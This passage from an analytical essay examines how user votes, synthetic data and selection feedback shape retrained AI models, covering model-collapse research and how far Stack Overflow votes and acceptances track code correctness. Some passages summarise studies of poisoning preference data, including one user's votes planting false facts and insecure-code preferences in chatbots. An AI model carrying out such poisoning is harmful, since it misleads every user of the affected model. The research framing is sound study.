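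(1 − q) × variance of e^r / average of e^r + q × covariance of e^r and e^s / average of e^s

The first term is the gain from ordinary users. The covariance in the second term is positive if the two groups tend to favour the same outputs and negative if they tend to favour opposite ones. It is zero for people who vote at random, so they only make the gain smaller. People with unusual tastes still help if their choices are positively correlated with everyone else's.

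A small group with opposite preferences may not stop the loop from improving answers. Suppose ordinary users favour the correct answer two to one and the other group favours `isdigit()` two to one. The correct answer still takes over as long as the second group makes up no more than a third of raters. If that group makes up 40 percent, the share of correct answers settles at 80 percent.

Altering carefully chosen votes can do much more damage than altering the same number at random. Wei and Zhang trained an image generator on the choices of simulated users who ranked ten classes of image from best to worst, and altered 20 percent of the recorded preferences. With random alterations, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, though results varied widely between runs. It produced mainly the least-liked classes when they chose which preferences to alter. Adding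 real images moved the output toward the mix of classes in the real data, but not toward the users' preferences.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Wei and Zhang assume in their proofs that each round of training finds the best possible model, and in their experiments that the attacker knows how many altered votes will reach the training data. A real attacker would know less, and a developer might remove suspicious votes, though that could also remove a minority's genuine preferences.

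An attacker can target a language model without controlling its training system. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's votes on chatbot answers could plant false facts that the model then repeated to all users. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of overall quality could miss the problem.

The effect depended heavily on how Hillel and colleagues asked the question. In one multiple-choice test, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent before the attack. When they asked open questions about false facts, the model mostly gave its original answers, and only a much larger attack had some effect. A preference for insecure code carried over to open-ended tasks more readily. They ran these attacks on open models with about seven billion parameters, and commercial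 systems may have defences that they could not test.

### Applying the theory to a real system

An obvious objection is that these models are stylised and have fixed update rules. Most assume that preferences stay the same and that each new AI model reproduces its training data perfectly. In practice, developers change their data and filters, test new versions, and withdraw models that behave badly. Readers also correct mistakes, which can make a popular answer less popular over time.

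A developer's filter can outweigh biased votes. In the 90 percent example, a filter that kept correct answers twice as often as wrong ones would make the wrong answer less common, because its odds would be multiplied by 1.5/2, or 0.75, each round. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) model a developer who filters outputs before the public votes on them. They prove that if some outputs are the top choice of both the developer and the public, only those survive in the long run. The proof also assumes that preferences are fixed, retraining is perfect, and the original data becomes a negligible share of the total.

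To find out whether errors would spread in a real product, researchers would first have to measure how strongly users favour them. They could show users pairs of answers from the same model, one independently confirmed to be correct and the other confirmed to be wrong. If users chose the wrong answer 60 percent of the time on every question, the factor would be 1.5, as in the example.

When the wrong answer's win rate varies between questions, its overall win rate can mislead. Suppose the wrong answer wins 60 percent of comparisons on nine questions out of ten but only 1 percent on the tenth, which gives it 54 percent overall. Shapira and colleagues instead average the wrong answer's log(wins/losses) across questions. That average is slightly negative here, so a preference model trained on these choices would favour correct answers on average.

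The researchers would also need to know how much of each training set is selected model output. If half of each set came from an unchanging source in which 90 percent of answers were correct, the correct share in the example would level off at about 84 percent instead of falling toward zero. They would then need to measure how closely a retrained model follows its data, for instance by training two copies on data with different amounts of the same error and comparing the copies' answers.

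The extensions require further measurements. To estimate how quickly preferences adapt, researchers could have users repeat the same comparisons after several months with a model, and compare the results with those of people who had not used it. For models that learn from each other, Zhang and colleagues suggest slightly changing one model's training data and observing how both respond, but they note that precise estimates are difficult for large models. A developer worried about malicious votes would need to know whether suspicious accounts favour the same answers as other users, and whether those answers pass an independent check.

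## The view that fresh human data decides the outcome

In several of the experiments above, real data limited the damage from biased selection. Some researchers go further and argue that the mix of human and model data matters more than how developers filter the model data, but they disagree about how worried to be. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a small share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving with more data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) responds to earlier warnings about collapse by arguing that developers can avoid it if they keep the human data they already have.

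### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account of model collapse, starts from the fact that a finite sample can miss rare cases. For example, Python's `isdigit()` also returns true for "²", a superscript two, which Python cannot convert to a whole number. Suppose one answer in 1,000 warns about this, and a model has learned every proportion exactly. If the model writes 1,000 answers for the next training set, the chance that none contains the warning is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

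If the developer has thrown away the older data, the next model cannot restore the warning, because nothing in its training set mentions it. If the warning survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it disappears within five rounds is about 73 percent, but the share of an answer that makes up 30 percent of the set typically changes by only about 1.5 percentage points per round.

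These accidents compound because each model learns from the previous sample as if it were the original data. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variety.

A larger dataset protects more content, but not all of it. An answer that is expected to appear three times in a sample has about a 5 percent chance of being absent, however large the sample is. Complete collapse, where only one output remains, would take far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that the number of rounds before this happens grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With as much text as the public web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

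Sampling is only one source of error. A model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may fail to find the best fit even with unlimited examples. These errors can add content that was not in the original data.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Later models trained without the original text predicted real text less well. They produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some passages that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers included a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

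They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from beam search rather than from finite samples.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers don't discard existing internet data after training each model. They compared two ways of retraining on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. In each round, the current model generated a new dataset of the same size. The researchers either replaced the old data with it or added it to all the earlier data, then trained a new model from scratch.

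They measured loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. Their smallest model, with nine million parameters, started with a loss of 1.82. When they replaced the data, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. The fourth model's loss was 1.74 when they let the data accumulate instead. A model with a loss of 1.82 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.91 corresponds to about 18.

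The accumulated dataset's larger size does not explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large, purely synthetic set, the fourth model's loss still rose to 2.18. The slight improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 is weaker evidence, since models trained on the accumulated data received more training steps.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was model output. That data protected the later models because it stayed the same from round to round, which makes it reference data in the sense used here.

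Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If the first model's error is E, the error of the nth model is

n × E when new data replaces old

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E when data accumulates

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

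In their experiment with pictures of faces, however, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated faces. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under the usual assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases outside those assumptions where collapse comes arbitrarily fast. Accumulation preserves the information in old human data without adding any, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that it cannot improve performance over successive rounds.

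### A lower limit on the error

Dohmatob and colleagues studied one round of training on a mixture. In their simplest case, also linear regression, the error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model must estimate, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. p is the share of synthetic examples, and c² measures how far the synthetic source is from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

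With 1 percent synthetic data, this lower limit is c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples when 10 percent of the data is synthetic, and at a million examples when 1 percent is. The claim that 1 percent is enough for collapse is correct in the sense that more data eventually stops helping, but the remaining error can be very small.

The researchers saw similar plateaus when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of existing stories and stories written by another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but did not reach one in this experiment.

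*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of lower limit for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model a few examples at a time. This method is closer to how developers train large networks.

Both results assume that the synthetic source stays equally wrong. In a loop, it can improve. If each round's synthetic data comes from the latest model, c² is that model's own error, and the formula becomes

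next error = σ²d/n + p² × current error

If every round includes fresh real data, the error settles at (σ²d/n)/(1 − p²). At p = 0.5, this is a third higher than the error with n real examples, and at p = 0.9 it is about five times as high. In both cases the error falls towards zero as n grows, so it no longer has a positive lower limit.

Whether the pessimistic result applies to a real system therefore depends on whether errors in model output shrink as models improve. Random errors should shrink, but errors that people prefer may not, because selection reintroduces them in every round. Old model output that stays on a website also keeps its original errors.

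### Competing definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under some, any increase in average error counts as collapse. Other definitions require the error to grow without limit, variety to vanish, rare content to disappear, or additional data to become less useful.

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error stopped growing. The results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues and of Dohmatob and colleagues are compatible for a similar reason, since an error can stay bounded and still never reach zero.

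Shumailov and colleagues proved that if one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the curve drifts arbitrarily far from the original while its spread shrinks to zero. This proof can mislead readers about the cause of the drift. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders at random, not because its spread shrinks.

They forecast that average performance will not fall catastrophically under realistic conditions, because developers keep old data, gather more and filter it better. But they expect models to lose some rare content, and they say it is unclear how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so their forecast is not an independent assessment of it. The forecast is less comforting than "collapse is avoidable" suggests, because programmers often need rare answers, and losing those would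 barely change an average over all text.

### How much fresh human data is enough

Two results from late 2026 have moved the dispute from whether human data helps to how much of it developers need. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a developer who cannot tell human and model examples apart. In each round, the developer receives new examples from both sources and estimates the average and spread of a bell curve from everything gathered so far. They prove that the estimates approach the true values if a fixed share of the new data, however small, is human.

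The share of real data can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t falls slowly enough, and is still about 22 percent at round 100. A share of 1/√t, which is 10 percent at round 100, falls too fast and leaves a permanent error.

The speed of improvement is a bigger practical problem. While less than half of the new data is synthetic, doubling the total data roughly halves the squared error in the estimated average, as it would with human data alone. Above half, progress slows sharply:

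| Synthetic share of new data | Increase in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 percent | 2 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 32 times |
| 99 percent | about 10^15 times |

When 99 percent of the data is synthetic, eventual improvement has no practical use. Reliable detection of model output would be most valuable when most of the data is synthetic but some new human data still arrives. In simulations with a million examples, 90 to 95 percent of them synthetic, removing all the synthetic examples helped about as much as increasing the effective amount of data a thousandfold.

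Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated photographs. Retraining on any mixture that included new real images improved on the first generator, but more slowly when the mixture had more generated images. Without new real images, quality never improved. When the share of generated images was large, progress stopped after some rounds, which the theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

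*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It treats a model as a list of probabilities for n possible outputs, and accounts for training errors and for sampling that makes likely outputs even more likely. An earlier analysis measured the Euclidean distance between two such lists, which can be small even when they assign probability to entirely different outputs. For example, if one list spreads its probability evenly over half of 10,000 outputs and the other over the remaining half, the distance is only 0.02.

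With a measure that doesn't shrink in this way, they find that keeping their error bound near 1/n requires the ratio of human to synthetic data to grow slightly faster than n^2.5, rather than n as the earlier analysis suggested. For 1,000 possible outputs, n^2.5 is about 32 million. Their proof guarantees stability at such ratios, but smaller ones may well work. The result is stronger evidence against the earlier guarantee than for the claim that real models need such ratios.

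The two papers differ mainly in what the model adds to the data. Turgeman and Tirer's model samples faithfully from what it has learned, so its errors have no consistent direction and fresh data can average them out. Marchi and colleagues allow a distortion in every round, which human data must then be used to counteract each time. Selection by users is also a recurring distortion, but neither paper includes it.

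### A recurring bias with fresh human labels

The limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved, δ(m + k)/m, applies to a recurring bias. It follows from a simple balance. Let b be the bias in the accumulated data once it has settled. In the worst case, the model adds δ, so its output has a bias of b + δ. New human examples have no added bias, and model examples make up k/(m + k) of what arrives, so

b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m

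The model's own bias is δ higher than the data's, or δ(m + k)/m. With m = 1,000 human and k = 4,000 model examples per round, the data's bias settles at 4δ and the model's at 5δ. If each model exaggerates a trait by 2 percentage points relative to its training data, the loop can exaggerate it by at most 10 points.

Taori and Hashimoto tested these numbers on a system that labels photographs of people and what they are doing. They looked at activities, such as cooking, where women made up 70 percent of the people in the original labels. The first model labelled 90 percent of the people as women, so δ was about 20 points. The limit, five times δ, was therefore about 100 points, which was too high to restrict the result. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97 percent. When half of the new labels came from people, it still reached 95 percent.

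In another test, where half of all images showed dogs, the first model's predictions were much closer to its data. The share of predictions that were dogs rose by only 0.8 points with four model labels for every human one, and by 0.3 points with equal numbers. Fresh human labels helped in both tests, but the size of each model's bias mattered far more than the mix of human and model labels. This counts against the strong form of the view, that the supply of human data alone decides the outcome.

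How a model chooses its output affects that bias. If two thirds of the people in a group of similar photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, a model that always gives the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, while one that samples its labels keeps the original proportions. Taori and Hashimoto found a similar difference in text, using the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetition. Over 13 rounds, the number per passage rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the predicted limit, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling.

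### Human data against a popular error

The example in which users slightly prefer `isdigit()` shows how far human data can hold back a popular error. Suppose that half of each training set comes from people, who are right 90 percent of the time. The other half is model output, selected so that the odds of a wrong answer rise by a factor of 1.5. If c is the current model's share of correct answers, then

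next c = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × c / (c + 1.5(1 − c))

Starting from 90 percent, the share falls to 88, 86 and 85 percent over three rounds and settles near 84. The settled value depends heavily on how much of each training set people wrote:

| Human share of each training set | Correct answers once the loop settles |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 89 percent |
| 50 percent | 84 percent |
| 30 percent | 68 percent |
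| 20 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 1 percent | 3 percent |

No mixture restores the full 90 percent. Turgeman and Tirer's result that any fixed share is enough does not apply here, because the errors are always in the same direction.

Keeping old data slows the growth of this error but does not stop it. Suppose the developer starts with one batch of human answers, adds an equal batch of selected model output in every round, and deletes nothing. The share of correct answers is about 79 percent after ten rounds and 59 percent after 100, and it continues to fall. This is much better than replacing the old data each round. However, the fixed limit on error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved does not apply here, because their proof assumes that model outputs contain only random noise.

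The protection also depends on people actually writing the answers in the human half. If they paste half of those answers from a model, and the pasted answers pass through the same selection, the true human share is 25 percent. The share of correct answers then settles at 60 percent, although the developer's records still show an even mix. If they paste four fifths, the share of correct answers settles at 26 percent.

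People can also learn the error from a model and write it themselves. If that lowers the human source's accuracy from 90 to 80 percent, the loop settles at 71 percent. Detecting model output would not help here, since people wrote every answer in the human half.

People may also stop posting. If they stop after the share of correct answers has settled at 84 percent, and each new model trains only on selected output from the previous one, that share falls to about half in four rounds and to 8 percent in ten.

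A developer can guard against this by keeping an archive of human text from before models became common. Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading laboratories have already collected such text. Drawing half of every training set from the archive would hold the example at 84 percent. But the archive has no answers to questions about software released after it closed, so the developer still needs people to write new ones or an independent check on the model's answers.

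## Whether votes and accepted answers track correctness on question-and-answer sites

In the models above, selection helps if people choose correct answers more often than wrong ones, and human-written data helps only to the extent that it is correct. Stack Overflow is a good place to test both conditions because its votes and acceptances are public, and researchers can check the same answers independently, for example by looking for known security flaws in the code.

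### What a vote and an acceptance record

New users start with one reputation point and gain more when others upvote their posts. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, explain that a user needs 15 points to upvote an answer and 125 to downvote one, so upvoting is easier than downvoting. The site tells people to upvote answers they find useful, but a vote does not record whether the voter ran the code or why they liked the answer. Voters can change a vote for only a few minutes unless someone edits the answer, so a programmer who discovers a flaw months later usually cannot withdraw an upvote.

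Only the asker can accept an answer, and only one per question. Askers can switch to a better answer later, but they rarely seem to. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found no switches in 52,177 cases where a commenter appeared to call an answer out of date.

An accepted answer may have been the only one, since Wang and colleagues found that most questions across Stack Exchange have only one reply. A lack of acceptance is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), which covers ten years of the Stack Exchange site for the Ethereum blockchain, acceptance rates differed by 47 percentage points between askers with different levels of reputation. Questions that included code had an acceptance rate only 5 points higher, after adjustment for asker, topic and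 date. Experienced askers may write clearer questions that attract better answers, or they may be more likely to return and accept an answer.

### Early votes and early answers

Voters can also influence each other. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site where readers vote on each other's comments. The researchers gave some of about 100,000 new comments an extra upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, the groups were equally good on average. An extra upvote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. The extra downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers compensated with upvotes.

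The herding was strongest on subjects such as politics, and the researchers found no significant effect for comments about information technology. Programmers can also test an answer before they vote. The experiment is a reason to suspect herding on Stack Overflow, but it did not measure herding there. Voters may also be influenced by the author's reputation. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users tended to upvote high-reputation authors regardless of the answer's quality.

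The first answer has an advantage even if every voter judges independently. Suppose that 200 people read a question and 5 percent of those who see an answer upvote it. An answer posted at the start gets 10 votes, while an equally good one posted after the first 120 readers gets 4. To match the early answer's 10 votes, the late one would have to appeal to two and a half times as large a share of its readers. Under the scoring rule of Askell and colleagues, the early answer scores 3 and the late one 2, so a preference model is trained to prefer the early answer. The asker may also have accepted the first working answer and left before the late one appeared.

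### Votes on insecure code

Security is hard for voters to judge because insecure code often runs without visible faults. Chen and colleagues searched Stack Overflow answers written between 2008 and 2017 for Java code that used security libraries. They kept code that had near-duplicates elsewhere on the site and checked it by hand for known weaknesses, such as outdated encryption. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

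On average, the insecure answers scored 14 and the secure ones 5, and the insecure answers' threads had about twice as many views. However, the scores did not differ significantly when compared by rank (p = 0.97), which suggests that a few very popular insecure answers raised the average. The difference in views was significant but small. A randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55 percent of the time. Users who posted secure answers had slightly higher reputations, but one chosen at random would have a higher reputation than a randomly chosen user who posted an insecure answer only about 54 percent of the time.

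The insecure answers were slightly older and had more time to collect votes, which probably explains part of the gap in average scores. Some of them, including 16 of the 17 from 2008 and 2009, recommended methods whose weaknesses became widely known only later. People who voted for those answers may have judged them reasonably at the time, but a model trained on the votes today still learns to favour the old methods.

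Acceptance was almost useless as a sign of security. Askers had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones. Keeping only accepted answers would lower the insecure share from 45.1 to 44.6 percent. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a selector this weak raises the tolerable share of wrong labels only from 50 to 50.5 percent.

Very high reputation was a better guide to security. Among 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 points, 34 percent were insecure, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that readers cannot rely on reputation to find a secure answer, and a failure rate of one in three supports that conclusion. Reputation might still help a developer filter millions of answers, since keeping only those by these users would raise the odds of a secure answer by more than half.

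The most common failures were in code for encrypted connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. A typical insecure answer made the program trust every certificate, the digital document that proves a server's identity. This removes a connection error but also lets an attacker impersonate the server. The asker sees at once that the error is gone but may never see the harm, much as the programmer who uses `isdigit()` sees it work on her own data.

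Code of this kind formed the largest group of near-identical insecure snippets, which appeared in 32 answers, including 13 that askers had accepted. One answer included a warning, six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had neither. Insecure groups were slightly larger on average than secure ones, with 3.8 copies against 3.0, so the training data for a model pretrained on the site would contain slightly more copies of each insecure snippet on average. But Chen and colleagues studied only duplicated code, and these answers had more views than most, so the 45 percent is not an estimate for all security answers on the site.

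### Insecure code in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how often insecure code from Stack Overflow appears in Android apps. They labelled 1,360 snippets by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to find 1,161 insecure snippets on the site. They then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code with the same structure and found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 of them, or 15 percent. One snippet, which accepted any certificate, was in 180,388 apps.

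Code from Stack Overflow questions appeared in 198,347 apps, while code from answers appeared in only 40,786, so most of this copying should not be attributed to votes on answers. People often post the code they already have when they ask for help, so some of that code may have reached both Stack Overflow and the apps from another source. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out.

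Their data on votes also differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Among answers whose code appeared in apps, the insecure ones scored slightly lower on average than the secure ones (4.4 versus 4.8). Together, the two results give little reason to think that voters prefer insecure code, and fit better with the idea that voters mostly do not notice whether code is secure.

Warnings did not seem to stop people from copying insecure code. Insecure snippets with a warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one, and the snippet found in 180,388 apps had such warnings. This is probably because widely read posts get both more warnings and more copying.

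In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of code on Stack Overflow with newer data. Four gave significantly different results, but the findings of Fischer and colleagues remained stable.

### How often the community corrects an answer

An early mistake would matter less if people corrected it before a developer collected the data. Zhang and colleagues searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete", then examined 669 confirmed cases of obsolete answers by hand. Someone had updated the obsolete answer in 20.5 percent of cases and added a new answer in 6.3 percent. These responses took 118 days on average.

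Of the full set of 52,177 flagged answers, 44.1 percent were accepted. People maintained the accepted answers somewhat better, updating at most 30.7 percent of them after the comment, compared with at most 24.8 percent of the others.

Obsolete answers are not always wrong. Nearly two thirds of the 669 obsolete answers still worked for people with older software. In 58 percent of cases, the comment flagging the answer came within a day of it, so most of the flagged answers were probably already out of date when they were posted.

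The sample includes only answers that someone noticed, and unnoticed ones presumably receive even fewer updates. In a check that did not depend on comments, Zhang and colleagues found 10,793 answers that cited internet standards that had since been replaced. People had updated only 5.7 percent of those answers.

Corrections often stay in the comments. In about 45 percent of the confirmed cases, a commenter supplied an updated solution. A careful reader can use it, but a developer who trains a model only on answers and their scores leaves out the correction while still using the original answer's score.

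Comments in general lead to changes more often than complaints about obsolescence do. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about a third of comments that called for an improvement went unaddressed. People may be willing to fix an answer they have just written but not one they wrote years ago about software they may no longer use.

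Some repairs take years. Jallow and Bugiel describe code from January 2013 with three security weaknesses. No one revised it until July 2020, and that edit fixed only two of them. The vulnerable share of the site's C and C++ code was larger in their newer data than in the original study, so edits had not kept pace with new problems in those languages. Activity on the site is falling, which leaves fewer people to make such repairs.

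Language models could take over some of this work. Bappon and colleagues built a tool that rewrites answers to address the comments on them, and 84.5 percent of the 58 practitioners who tried it said they would use or recommend it. But its instructions require the model to apply a requested change even if it looks wrong, so the tool can speed up the community's corrections without checking whether they are right.

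### Evidence that approval carries some quality

*GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (Licorish, Woodford and colleagues, 2025) compared votes and acceptance with the results of automatic code checkers, which count violations of rules for reliability, readability, performance and security. The researchers ran the checkers on Java answers from 2014 to 2016 and analysed 50,717 snippets with violations.

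Accepted answers had fewer violations once the analysis accounted for code length and other features, but the difference was tiny. The coefficient was −0.033 on a transformed scale. If that was the square-root scale the researchers used for each type of violation, an accepted snippet would have about a quarter of a violation fewer than a comparable unaccepted snippet with 15. Without the adjustment, acceptance had no significant correlation with violations of reliability or readability rules.

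Scores tracked violations slightly better, with a correlation of −0.09 for reliability violations and −0.13 for readability violations, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Part of this may reflect length, because longer code has more violations and highly voted answers tend to contain shorter code. In the adjusted analysis, the coefficient for the score was close to zero. The checkers also don't measure correctness, since most of the violations concerned readability and a function can follow every rule and still return the wrong result.

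Amendola and colleagues found a stronger link when they asked paid raters who worked in information technology to choose between two answers to a question without seeing names or votes. Ten raters judged each question. Across 184 questions, the raters' choice matched the accepted answer 66 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. However, the raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

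The odds of about two to one that Amendola and colleagues found are much better than the nearly even odds that Chen and colleagues found for security, but the two studies measured different things. Raters and askers can both see whether an answer addresses the question and is clearly explained, but neither can easily spot a weak encryption method in the code. Clearly explained answers may well be more likely to contain correct code, but Amendola and colleagues did not test the code.

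Readers can also miss mistakes in an answer that is clearly written. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They checked its answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52 percent of the answers. In a separate test, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 35 percent of the time and overlooked its errors 39 percent of the time. When they preferred an incorrect answer, they said they chose it because it was thorough and well written.

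The 52 percent figure describes a 2023 model, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. The finding about readers may last longer, although 12 people is a very small sample and newer models make different mistakes. That finding also partly supports the view that people select well, since the programmers favoured the human answers overall and noticed most of the errors. Kabir and colleagues used the accepted human answers as the comparison, so how often those answers were wrong is unknown.

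### What preference models learn from votes

Even if individual votes are poor evidence of correctness, a model trained on millions of them may still learn something about it. Wang and colleagues tested this by training preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They then measured how well the models ranked answers from other sources.

The clearest gains came on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent text that contained a planted error or did not address the question. Models of every size improved steadily there with more training pairs. Model size mattered more on six tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, where one answer was known to be right. The smallest model improved on none, the seven-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the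 largest improved on all six.

Training on more votes did not help the models predict the preferences of particular judges. Wang and colleagues tested the models against choices by visitors to a chatbot comparison site, ratings by trained annotators, and judgements by GPT-4. Performance soon levelled off or got worse as training continued.

The researchers' main explanation is style. Some of these judges favoured long answers with many headings and lists, while the preference models came to rely less on such features. Early in training, a model correctly ranked 82 percent of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then rose on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because more training pairs brought no improvement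 on these tests even after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

A larger lead in votes might seem to make a pair more reliable. Wang and colleagues grouped their pairs by the difference in score, counting acceptance as one extra upvote, and trained a model on each group. The results, in percent of pairs ranked correctly, follow no consistent pattern:

| Difference in score | Tests with a known right answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
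|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 59.4 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| 3–5 | 59.5 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| 6–10 | 59.3 | 85.5 | 73.2 |
| 11 or more | 60.5 | 85.2 | 71.1 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections of tests that cover chat, code, reasoning or mathematics, and safety. Larger gaps were associated with better results on RewardBench but worse results on RM-Bench.

A likely reason is that the vote gap between two answers depends heavily on how many people read the question. If 12 percent of readers upvote one answer and 10 percent upvote the other, the expected gap is one vote after 50 readers and 20 votes after 1,000. The larger gap is better evidence that readers prefer the first answer, but they may prefer it because it is shorter or was posted earlier. Training on many pairs averages out chance errors, so pairs with small gaps can be nearly as useful as pairs with large ones.

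Models can learn something about correctness from votes. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs picked the right answer 62 percent of the time on tests with a known answer, compared with 59 percent for Reddit pairs and 58 percent for Quora pairs. It is unclear how much of this knowledge came from the votes. The models had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and may mainly have learned from the votes how to use that knowledge when comparing answers. This would help explain why larger models gained more.

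Wang and colleagues also found signs that some votes favor the worse answer. When they removed answer pairs on which an existing preference model disagreed with the voters, the Stack Exchange data gave notably better results only on the tests with a known right answer.

### Questions where the crowd was wrong

A preference model can be more accurate than the votes it learns from. If voters usually favour code that handles unusual inputs, the model may learn that pattern and rank the better conversion code above `isdigit()`, even though voters ranked that pair the other way. This works if the voters' mistakes are scattered. If they repeatedly favour short code that handles only the common case, the model is more likely to learn that preference.

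None of these studies measured how often vote-trained models were correct on the questions where the crowd was wrong, and overall accuracy does not show this. Suppose voters prefer the correct answer on 80 percent of questions. A model that copies them exactly is also right on 80 percent, but it rewards every error they made. Another model could reach the same 80 percent by being right on 90 percent of the questions the voters got right and 40 percent of those they got wrong.

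Researchers could separate the two cases with existing data. They would hold out of training the questions where the lower-voted answer passes an independent check and the higher-voted one fails, then count how often a vote-trained model ranks the passing answer higher. To measure how much of any failure came from the votes, they would train a second copy of the same starting model on pairs labelled by tests. Some of the questions could come from the security answers that Chen and colleagues labelled. For ordinary code, they would need tests with inputs that the voters probably never tried, such as "-5".

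## Whether accepted suggestions and committed code track correctness

Stack Overflow readers can vote for code they never run, but programmers who accept a suggestion or commit a change put the code into a working program, where its mistakes may show up. AI developers can select training code using a repository's stars, accepted suggestions, edits that stay in the codebase, merged changes, and test results. Each of these is usually better evidence of correctness than the one before.

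Some errors get past nearly all of them. The `isdigit()` code works until someone enters "-5". A call to an outdated library function may work for years after the library's maintainers replaced it, even if they replaced it because it was insecure. Programmers can star, accept, keep and merge both kinds of code in good faith, so catching these errors may require a test of the exact case.

### Repository stars

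A GitHub star applies to the whole repository, so a careless script counts for as much as the code that made the project popular.

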